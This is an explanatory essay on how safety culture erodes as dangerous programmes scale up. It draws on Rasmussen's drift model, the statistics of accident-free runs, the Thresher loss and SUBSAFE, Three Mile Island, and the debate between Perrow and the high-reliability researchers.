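# Safety culture and its reform in organisations that scale up dangerous programmes

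## Why growing programmes become less safe

Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that decide how people in an organisation act on danger, especially when the rules don't cover a situation or are expensive to follow. It matters most in high-stakes programmes, where one failure can kill many people or cause irreversible harm. Examples include nuclear submarines, crewed spaceflight, laboratories that handle lethal pathogens, oil refineries and, arguably, by 2026, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Organisations that run such programmes seldom choose their own pace. A government, board or owner gives them a mandate, which is a task with a budget and usually a deadline. When the mandate grows, so that the same organisation must deliver more, sooner or for less money, safety can get worse without anyone deciding that it should.

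Much of the danger arises because production can rise before the equipment, expertise and inspection needed to keep it safe. In a hypothetical example, a ministry wants an explosives factory to double its output within two years. The managers can start raising production at once by running the existing mixers for longer and putting off maintenance, but the money for new mixers has to wait for next year's budget. New chemists need a year or two beside experienced ones before they can recognise a bad batch, and the experienced ones are now busy with production. The inspectorate still has only three people who understand the process.

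The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a similar lag across whole industries in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Technology changes faster than management structures, which in turn change faster than legislation and regulation. He estimated that regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to write adequate detailed rules. Oversight can also weaken while the work goes on. By his account, competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s kept insurers and national administrations from restraining shipowners, and the owners gained influence over the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships.

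### The basic terms

Production pressure is the push from schedules, budgets or competitors to deliver more, sooner or cheaper. In the factory, the plant manager's bonus depends on monthly tonnage, so the manager postpones the overhaul of the mixers from March to June. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares three well-known disasters with present-day AI companies and describes production pressure as an incentive to reduce the friction that safety processes impose. The overhaul is friction of this kind, and postponing it for three months may not look reckless to anyone.

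Safety culture affects what workers do in situations the manual doesn't cover. Suppose a worker on the night shift smells solvent near a mixer, but no alarm has sounded and no rule mentions smells. In a good safety culture she stops the line and expects her supervisor to thank her, but in a poor one she carries on because the last person who stopped it spent a week explaining himself.

The term also appears in official findings. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's part in the crash as the probable cause. The board also listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed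 to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a last safeguard held. If a batch in the factory overheats and the relief valve releases the pressure, managers can take this as proof that the valve works or as a warning that only the valve prevented an explosion. Both readings fit the facts, but the first appeals to managers who are behind schedule because it doesn't require them to stop and make changes.

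Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. In a factory, for example, the maintenance department may know that a relief valve has stuck twice, while the production planners know that batches have run hotter since an order doubled. Each department sends a reassuring summary up its own reporting line, so the director doesn't learn of the combined danger.

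The burden of proof can shift from those who want to proceed to those who object. Before the ministry's order, the production staff could run a hotter batch only after showing that it was safe. A year later, an engineer who objects to the hotter batches has to show that one of them will explode. She cannot, because she has only a suspicion and the valve log is in another department. Barkett and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to production pressure. It is easy to overlook because the written procedure may not have changed.

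### Rasmussen's boundary model

Rasmussen, who had worked on industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, combined these pressures in one model. He began by observing that instructions leave many choices open and that, in practice, people never follow them to the letter. Civil servants can disrupt their office without walking out, just by working strictly by the rules. Even operators of nuclear power stations modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and time. Rasmussen's model describes what influences the choices that the rules leave open.

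The possible ways of doing a job can be pictured as an area with three edges. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload becomes more than people will bear. Beyond the third, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, an irreversible error or accident may follow. On any given day, actual practice is at some point inside the area.

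That point moves constantly. People try a shortcut, change the order of two steps, or skip a check on a busy afternoon. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian movement, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. On their own, the variations would have no overall direction, but two steady pressures give them one. Management wants efficiency, which pushes practice away from economic failure, and workers try to save effort, which pushes it away from overload. Variations that save money or effort tend to survive, so practice moves towards the one remaining edge, the safety boundary, although nobody intends it to.

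Managers see in the accounts that they are nearing the economic edge, and workers notice that they are nearing overload because they are tired. There is often no such signal at the safety boundary, because engineers protect hazardous systems with several layers of defence so that one failure does no harm. The factory has a temperature limit, an alarm, a relief valve and a blast wall. If someone disconnects an alarm that keeps going off, nothing happens that day or the next, because the other layers hold. Worse, the layers depend on one another. An operator who runs a batch hot is safe as long as the valve works, but another department has postponed the valve's overhaul, so it may not. The postponement has moved the operator's safety boundary, even though he is doing exactly what he did last month. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically wherever cost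 pressure dominates.

Rasmussen's worked example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The British government's summary page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. In Rasmussen's causal map, a shipyard had added equipment, which added weight, truck companies had routines that led to excess loads, and the ship carried too many passengers. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, the docking procedure had changed, and there was time pressure. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and at different times, each trying to cut costs locally, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability and docking. Once these decisions had been made, one person's act could trigger the accident.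 Rasmussen argued that in such cases, if that act had not occurred, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

An organisation can widen the safety margin, but people tend to adapt by using up the extra room. Rasmussen gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety culture campaigns can move practice back from the boundary, but only while they continue. He thought it more promising to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people who work near it, and let them learn to cope there. In the factory, a display beside each mixer might show the date of the valve's last successful test.

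Rasmussen wrote more about competitive markets than about growing mandates, but his argument applies to both with little change. When a programme must produce more on the same budget, managers need more from every pound and workers have more to do in every shift, which strengthens both the push to cut costs and the push to save effort. Growth also adds departments and contractors, so there are more people whose shortcuts can shift the limit of safe work for someone else.

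Rasmussen's model gives no way to calculate how fast practice drifts or how much margin remains, and he supported it largely with court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Dobbe, drawing on the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson, concludes from the model that if the drift is predictable, designers can prevent it or operators can detect it through early indicators of rising risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, and held that complex and tightly linked systems will eventually produce accidents whatever their operators do. The court reports are not enough to support Leveson's claim that drift can be prevented or detected early. They show that practice had drifted before these accidents, but not that anyone watching at the time could have told dangerous drift from harmless drift.

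### What a run of successes proves

Managers who cannot see the boundary can judge safety only by the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. Barkett and colleagues call relying on this "false assurance from prior success" and consider it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster. That is a little too strong, because a clean run is some evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than it feels like. How weak it is can be quantified.

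Suppose each operation in a programme has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, independently of the others. The programme then has about a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of completing its first 24 operations without a failure. If it does, its managers may have grown more confident with each success, but the next operation still has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 24 is about 38%.

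A record of successes can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. By the usual convention, the record excludes a failure rate at 95% confidence if that many successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. For 24 successes, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. The 24 successes alone therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of about 12%, or roughly one disaster in every eight or nine attempts.

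Statisticians approximate this upper limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for more than 30 trials. For 24 trials it yields 12.5%, slightly above the exact figure.

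| Successes in a row | Chance of such a run if 1 operation in 50 fails | Failure rate that the run cannot exclude (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 25.9% |
| 24 | 62% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |

A programme thus needs about 150 operations without a failure before the count alone excludes a failure rate of 1 in 50, and about 3,000 before it excludes 1 in 1,000. Many high-stakes programmes never repeat an operation that often. The 95% confidence level is also only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small medical trials, favours a formula that lets the user choose another level. At 99%, the upper limit on the failure rate after 24 successes rises to about 17%.

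The count need not be the only evidence, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, compares the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior knowledge. It finds such knowledge especially valuable when there have been no failures, partly because the standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting results. After 24 successes, for example, an initial assumption that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 failure in 26 operations. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral starting point, gives 1 in 50. The paper favours candid estimates that use all the available information over deliberately cautious ones. In the factory, that information includes the valve log, and because the valve stuck twice, the 24 clean batches are weaker evidence of safety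 than they would otherwise be.

How much a clean safety record shows also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask three things about any report of zero harm: how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A factory can report a perfect record for years if it counts only explosions and not every opening of a relief valve.

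Finally, the arithmetic assumes a constant failure rate, which Rasmussen's model gives reason to doubt. If practice is drifting towards the boundary, the early successes came from a safer factory than the one running now, and the next batch's failure rate may exceed even the 12% limit.

### The bias in the evidence

The history of high-stakes programmes since the 1950s offers evidence on how pressure affects safety, which reforms worked, and whether they lasted. Much of the best evidence comes from official inquiries, which governments set up after disasters, so plants that have run for decades without an accident don't receive the same scrutiny. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because the records were detailed, and they accept that such cases establish how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

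Accident reports alone cannot show how much a common practice adds to risk. Suppose that a hundred factories postpone their overhauls and five of them explode. Investigators will find a postponed overhaul in all five cases. Postponement may be deadly, but nobody can say how much it added to the risk without also examining the other ninety-five factories and those that kept to their maintenance schedules. Barkett and colleagues also cite a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of drift in every sector. This suggests that the pattern is general, but a habit common to all sectors is by itself a poor predictor of which programmes will fail.

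Hindsight also distorts explanations of accidents. Rasmussen observed that because people depart from the rules every day, investigators can easily find someone who broke one, and that accident reviews often conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Investigators can make the same mistake with schedule pressure, because most large programmes have memos about deadlines, and any of them can look like a cause after an accident.

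Reforms are even harder to judge, because a short run without failures is weak evidence for them too. If a programme used to fail once in 50 operations and completes 24 after a reform without a failure, the reform may have achieved nothing. It helps to compare sites with and without the reform, and to count near misses, which are more frequent than disasters. But those counts depend on people's willingness to report, which is itself part of safety culture. If reports of near misses double after a reform, the work may have become more dangerous, or staff may have become more willing to report.

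## The nuclear navy and its submarine safety programme, 1948 onwards

The United States Navy expanded its nuclear submarine fleet rapidly during the Cold War. A Navy court of inquiry sat in spring 1963, after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank with everyone on board. It reported that the Navy's annual shipbuilding programme had grown from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion in the four years to 1963. Since then, two organisations with very different structures have overseen nuclear submarine safety. Naval Reactors, which dates from 1948, is responsible for the nuclear propulsion plant. The Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the *Thresher* sank, covers the parts that keep the sea out and bring the submarine back to the surface.

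### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who founded Naval Reactors and ran it for almost 34 years, made it responsible for the whole life of a reactor. It designs the plant, oversees its construction, writes the operating procedures, trains the crews, inspects the ships and eventually disposes of the reactor. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the 2003 testimony to Congress by Rickover's third successor, says that a junior engineer who works on a component's design is often responsible for the same system years later, when it is in service. Engineers who expect this have good reason to make the system easy to maintain.

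Because the Navy operated the ships but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear research, Rickover obtained authority in both. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved this dual role by executive order, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director is both a four-star admiral and a senior Department of Energy official, and serves for eight years, twice as long as a presidential term. Officials who want a ship back at sea sooner therefore can't simply wait a year or two for a more obliging director.

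Problems could reach the director through few layers of management. In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 staff, and about 50 people reported directly to the director. The captains of nuclear ships also had to report to him on their propulsion plants, and his staff audited ships, shipyards, suppliers and training centres. When engineers disagreed, the staff put both sides to him before he decided. According to Bowman, they worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before asking which of those fitted the budget and schedule.

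Bowman thought safety should be part of every job, so he did not want a separate safety department that policed everyone else. But he kept a small section of full-time safety analysts, partly to check that their colleagues were not "normalizing" threats to safety. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept an anomaly because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

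Naval Reactors was responsible for 103 reactors in 2003, and Bowman reported that nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. He was describing his own organisation, and counting only reactor accidents is a narrow measure of safety. The loss of the *Thresher* doesn't count against this record, because searchers found no radioactivity above the normal background.

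The structure also made it harder to staff the growing fleet. Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to enter the nuclear programme and rejected many whom the Navy's personnel chief, Vice Admiral William Smedberg, considered well qualified. Smedberg told the court of inquiry that Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, were arriving faster than he could produce officers for them. He had asked for 117 experienced officers from conventional submarines to enter nuclear training over three years. Rickover disagreed, the Secretary of the Navy settled on 19, and a year later 14 had started. Smedberg accepted that Rickover was responsible for reactor safety and had a right to set his own standards. But strict selection left fewer experienced officers available, and three months before her last dive the *Thresher* lost both her captain and his deputy because of the shortage.

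### The loss of the *Thresher*

The *Thresher* was the first submarine of a new class. According to an analysis of the inquiry record published by the U.S. Naval Institute, she was meant to operate at depths of up to about 1,300 feet, known as her test depth, compared with 700 feet for earlier designs. On 10 April 1963, after nine months in the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, she began a deep test dive off Cape Cod. She sank with 129 people on board, 17 of them civilians.

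The court thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater then caused an electrical fault, the reactor shut down automatically, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to rise by using compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but the air system was too weak and prone to freezing. When the court had the system tested on a sister ship, ice blocked and ruptured the strainers in the air line within about thirty seconds.

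This reconstruction is still disputed. A U.S. Naval Institute article written 60 years after the loss argues that a major flood would have made a loud, distinctive sound, which the escort ship's crew didn't hear. It suggests that smaller leaks had made the submarine too heavy. According to the Navy's public account, the court could not conclusively determine the cause. The court's findings about the shipyard are better supported because they rest on documents and testimony, and the weaknesses they describe were serious whether or not a pipe burst.

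The *Thresher* had about 3,000 pipe joints sealed with a silver alloy in systems where a leak could be dangerous. Joints of this type had already failed on six submarines, including the *Thresher*. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's design and construction authority, ordered the shipyard to test as many as possible with a new ultrasonic method. The yard did the work on condition that it would not delay the ship. By 29 November it had tested 145 old joints, of which 13.8% failed. Five days later the yard decided not to test more, which would have meant stripping insulation from the pipes. Neither the Bureau nor anyone above the *Thresher*'s captain in the operational command learned of the results or the decision.

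At that failure rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints were substandard. The estimate is rough, because the yard had tested the joints that were easiest to reach. Senior officers nevertheless trusted the rest, partly because the original joints had survived more than 40 dives to test depth. By the arithmetic for clean runs, 40 dives without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 7% per dive. The officers were also reassured that the joints had survived tests with underwater explosions, but workers were still finding damage from those explosions in March 1963.

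The yard was under heavy production pressure. It had planned about 35,000 man-days of work on the *Thresher* but used over 100,000, and it moved the completion date five times. It was also building five other submarines, converting one and overhauling five over the same period. As the shipbuilding budget grew, the ceiling on the Bureau's civilian staff in Washington fell from 3,800 to 3,100, and the number of specialist engineering officers in the Navy fell from 1,057 to about 840. The yard's design division had five assistant superintendents in 1956 and none by 1963. In some cases the yard used building specifications "as goals rather than requirements". The court attributed the shortcomings to rapid technical change and the accelerated pace of the submarine programme, and blamed no individual.

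Its evidence also shows that Portsmouth's quality assurance staff had grown from 152 to 243 in two years and that spending on them had more than doubled, which complicates any account that blames cuts to inspection. But the quality assurance division did not report directly to the shipyard's commander, and inspectors did not record defects that workers could easily correct. Even with more inspectors, therefore, the commander never received a full count of the defects, and managers could not see how often the yard's processes went wrong.

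Different authorities oversaw safety in the *Thresher*'s nuclear systems and in its other systems. *What Sank The Thresher?*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that after a joint failed on the submarine in May 1961, Rickover required welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater. The technical specifications for the other systems were fairly similar, but nobody with comparable power insisted on the same change. The court found that no organisation in the Navy had submarine safety as its sole responsibility.

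Even Rickover's office did not fully reconcile the reactor's safety with the ship's. The standard procedure after a reactor shutdown was to cut off steam to the engines. Naval Reactors had developed an alternative that used the reactor's remaining heat for a few minutes of propulsion, which Rickover testified was enough to reach the surface. He had authorised it for one missile submarine but not for the *Thresher*. Her crew had very little time to save the ship by other means, because the hull collapsed about seven minutes after the reactor's cooling pumps appear to have stopped. In a drill at the pier shortly before the accident, the crew had taken 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

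### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the loss. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) describes the programme most fully. Sullivan, who was in charge of its technical requirements, was addressing a congressional committee interested in lessons for NASA after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. SUBSAFE deliberately covers only the structures, systems and components that keep the submarine watertight or allow it to recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission. The Navy marks the boundary on diagrams for each submarine, so a worker can check whether SUBSAFE covers a particular valve.

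Every job inside the SUBSAFE boundary must leave what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, including weld records, pressure test results and the signature of the worker who certifies that the job met the requirements. Without this evidence the Navy cannot certify the submarine, however good the work was. The rule places the burden of proof on those who want to dive, whereas in 1962 the Portsmouth yard could leave thousands of joints untested because nobody had shown that they were bad.

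The Navy reviews the evidence for certification before sea trials and again before it allows the submarine to operate without restrictions. Afterwards, anyone who works on a part inside the boundary must document what they opened and how they restored it. Audits of individual submarines check a sample of the records and installed equipment. Separate audits cover the organisations that do the work, including shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

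Three offices take part in the decision to certify a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and delivery, and presents the evidence. The technical authority owns the standards and decides whether to allow an exception, so the programme manager cannot waive a standard to meet the schedule. The submarine safety office runs the audits and checks that everyone has followed SUBSAFE's requirements. Any of the three can halt certification until the others have resolved its objection.

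This is nearly the opposite of Naval Reactors, where authority is concentrated in one director. In both, though, the person responsible for the delivery date cannot relax the safety standard alone.

### The arithmetic of several vetoes

Extra vetoes stop more dangerous decisions but also more safe ones. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann built a theory of organisational reliability on Martin Landau's earlier work on redundancy, the use of overlapping parts so that one failure does not bring down the whole. Suppose three reviewers each miss a real danger 10% of the time and wrongly object to a safe dive 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can veto a dive, they will allow 0.1% of dangerous dives and block about 27% of safe ones.

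If three reviewers each judge a dive wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another, and any of them can stop it, a dangerous dive goes ahead only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A safe dive goes ahead only when none of them objects, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so they needlessly stop about 27% of safe dives.

| Decision rule | Dangerous dives that go ahead | Safe dives stopped |
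|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can stop the dive | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve the dive | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A majority vote prevents more dangerous dives than a single reviewer and causes fewer needless stops, so individual vetoes need a further justification. If 1 proposed dive in 100 is dangerous, giving each reviewer a veto causes about 890 more needless stops than a majority vote for every additional dangerous dive it prevents. That may be justified when a needless stop means a few more days at the pier and a dangerous dive can kill more than a hundred people. But each needless stop is more disruptive for a navy that has promised twice as many submarines, and its managers will be tempted to treat the reviewers as the problem.

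The gain also depends heavily on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a flaw in data that all three use. The flaw then misleads all three at once in 5% of dangerous cases, and just over 5% of dangerous dives go ahead, about fifty times as many as before. Needless stops can remain at 27%, so the organisation still has the needless stops of three reviewers but little more protection than one would give. A shared boss can do even more damage. If pressure from above leads each reviewer to overlook half of all dangers, 12.5% of dangerous dives go ahead even when the reviewers' remaining errors are independent, which is more than with a single reviewer who is free of the pressure.

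SUBSAFE's checks were not entirely independent in 2003. Sullivan described its three offices as organisationally independent, and his own directorate, which had final authority on technical requirements, was outside the submarine directorate. But the safety office and the technical representative who took part in certification both belonged to the submarine directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls. Two of the three people with a veto were in the same chain of command as the official who needed their agreement.

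### What the record of losses supports

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost only the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board and was not SUBSAFE-certified. *Reflections on safety* (2024), a blog post by a former spacecraft engineer, reports that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

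Chance alone is a poor explanation for a change this large. If losses had continued at the old average rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines between 1963 and 2003, and the probability of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. But the old average covers the years since 1915, when submarines were primitive. If better technology had already reduced the rate to one loss in ten years by 1963, the probability of at most one loss in the next 40 years would be 9%, and at one loss in 20 years it would be 41%. The record is strong evidence that submarines became safer after 1915, but much weaker evidence that SUBSAFE was the reason.

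After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy also temporarily restricted all submarines to a depth of 500 feet, approved the emergency use of reactor heat and fitted a new system for blowing the ballast tanks. Some of these changes might have saved submarines even if the paperwork had stayed as poor as it was in 1962. SUBSAFE's safety office became an independent organisation only in 1985, so the first two decades of the record provide little evidence about the present division of powers.

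The loss of the *Scorpion* is ambiguous evidence for SUBSAFE certification. *Reflections on safety* blames schedule pressure for her lack of certification and links that lack to her loss. But Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If he was right, her loss is no argument for certification, and a certified submarine could also sink from causes that the programme does not cover.

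Funding may also explain part of the record. Bowman said that Naval Reactors asked for more time or money when it needed them, which is easier for a military programme of national importance than for a company with impatient customers. But the command responsible for SUBSAFE was under orders to shrink, and although it had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, departures left it with a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress he was concerned about its ability to oversee the quality of submarine work in the near future.

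### Complacency and forged records

SUBSAFE's standards weakened after two decades of success. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures led the Navy's chief engineer to appoint a group of experienced reviewers. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and a lax attitude to parts of the submarines' configuration. People were beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, almost exactly as the court had found at Portsmouth in 1963.

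This is good evidence that even a safety programme founded in response to a disaster can drift in the way Rasmussen described. It is also evidence that SUBSAFE could correct itself, because the reviewers found the problem before any certified submarine sank. The Navy strengthened the review of SUBSAFE work. A growing number of its staff don't remember the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, and the Navy makes staff attend annual training based on it, in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

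Audits are less reliable when records are falsified. In 2017, forged test results were discovered at a foundry that supplied steel for the Navy's submarines. An auditor who compares a certificate with the standard will accept a convincing forgery, and so will the programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office, because they all read the same certificate. To catch the fraud, one of them would have to cut a sample from the steel and retest it.

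## Three Mile Island and the argument over preventable accidents, 1979 onwards

The Navy put its reactors under a single director with his own inspectors, but civilian nuclear power in the United States had no equivalent. By 1979 dozens of electricity companies, many with only one or two reactors, were running about 70 between them under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The accident led the companies to set up their own inspectorate. It also started a long argument among social scientists and engineers about whether good organisation can prevent such accidents or only postpone them.

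### The accident and the missed warning

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water drained through the open valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started to replace the water, but the operators cut them back because a gauge suggested that the system was too full and they had been strongly warned in training against overfilling it. About half of the core melted, but very little radioactive material escaped from the site.

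President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the operators had made serious mistakes, but that poor training, confusing procedures and the layout of the control room had made such mistakes likely. The four men on shift were not novices, as all had trained in the nuclear navy. The commission thought that the utility, Metropolitan Edison, lacked the knowledge and staff to run the plant properly. It criticised the NRC just as severely, because NRC staff had concentrated on licensing new plants and on large pipe breaks, and had neglected small failures and the people who would have to deal with them. The commission thought that complying with the regulations was not enough, and wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the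 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Much the same sequence had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the gauge misled the operators in the same way, and they too cut back the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes an operator worked out what had happened and closed a second valve on the same line. The following February a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Bert Dunn, warned his colleagues that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. Two departments were still discussing them a year later, and no utility had received them when the valve stuck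 at Three Mile Island. Some NRC staff had also recognised the danger, but the agency did not alert the other plants.

The people who ran reactors had never heard of the near miss, even though others understood it and nobody had hidden anything. This is a clear case of Vaughan's structural secrecy, here spread across a manufacturer, a regulator and several utilities.

### Perrow's normal accidents

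Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission, thought better training and management would not have removed the main cause of the accident. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes this line as typical of his view. His argument rests on two properties of a technology.

Perrow distinguished two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see in time. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the gauge would each have been a minor problem alone. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have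 time to sort out a problem. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways, so engineers can plan for most failures. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow believed nuclear plants were, a small failure can spread before anyone understands it.

Perrow did not think the usual remedies would help much. Backup equipment adds parts and so creates more unexpected interactions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the dilemma of reorganisation as a choice between central control, which keeps everyone's actions consistent, and local control, which lets operators decide quickly. Perrow held that complex, tightly coupled systems need both at once and that no organisation can fully provide both. He concluded that the United States should give up nuclear power.

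Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the nature of the system, and such accidents may still be very rare. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile Perrow with his critics, replied that an accident's inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait for it is longer than the system will operate. That is reasonable for one plant but less so for a growing industry. If each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, a single plant has a 0.4% chance of one in 40 years. The chance of at least one meltdown over the same period is 33% among 100 such plants and 80% among 400. A government that orders many more plants therefore needs each of them to be safer than the old ones just to keep the total risk where it was.

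### The Berkeley field studies

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction. They observed work on two aircraft carriers, in air traffic control, and at a utility that ran a power grid and a nuclear plant. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier credits the group with reviving the study of normal operations through ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work over long periods. This was useful because researchers in the field had until then relied mostly on accident reports.

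Researchers found a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma on aircraft carriers. The Navy's chain of command is strict, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can abort a landing. At least three people, overseen by a more senior officer, share control of how the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft) is set. Central authority sets the goals and training, and people on the spot make urgent decisions within them.

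Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings in 1999 into five habits of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, which proposes the same habits for teams of people and AI systems, explains them as follows:

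- Preoccupation with failure: staff study near misses closely, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: managers hire people with different backgrounds and invite adversarial reviews, so that an odd reading gets more than one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps track of the whole system and asks whether its known inputs account for what it is doing.
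- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising together before they need to.
- Under-specification of structures: decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt the work. Later lists usually call this deference to expertise.

The studies could not establish that these habits caused the good safety records, because the researchers had chosen organisations that were already safe and did not compare them with similar organisations that had accidents.

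The researchers also saw these organisations late in their development. They later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that they had known little about past practice, and that the performance they observed had taken many years to reach in every case. This is a problem for anyone applying the habits to a fast-growing programme. An air traffic controller whose job has barely changed in decades can learn what a normal evening looks like, but an engineer at a plant with new equipment and a third of its staff newly hired has much less to compare an odd reading with.

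### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose to study the American nuclear arsenal. It looked like a hard case for Perrow because the military had money, discipline and many layers of backup, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. If the Berkeley group was right, the archives should show a well-defended system whose staff learned from their mistakes. Perrow's theory implied frequent close calls, often caused by the safeguards themselves.

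Sagan found many close calls. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms across the region. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were starting down the runway when an officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them.

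The Air Force's monitoring of its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland also illustrates Perrow's point about redundancy. The Air Force kept an armed bomber circling nearby so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base was under attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once and had good reason to think that the Soviet Union had attacked. The planners had not considered that the bomber, which they had added to prevent a false alarm, could cause one.

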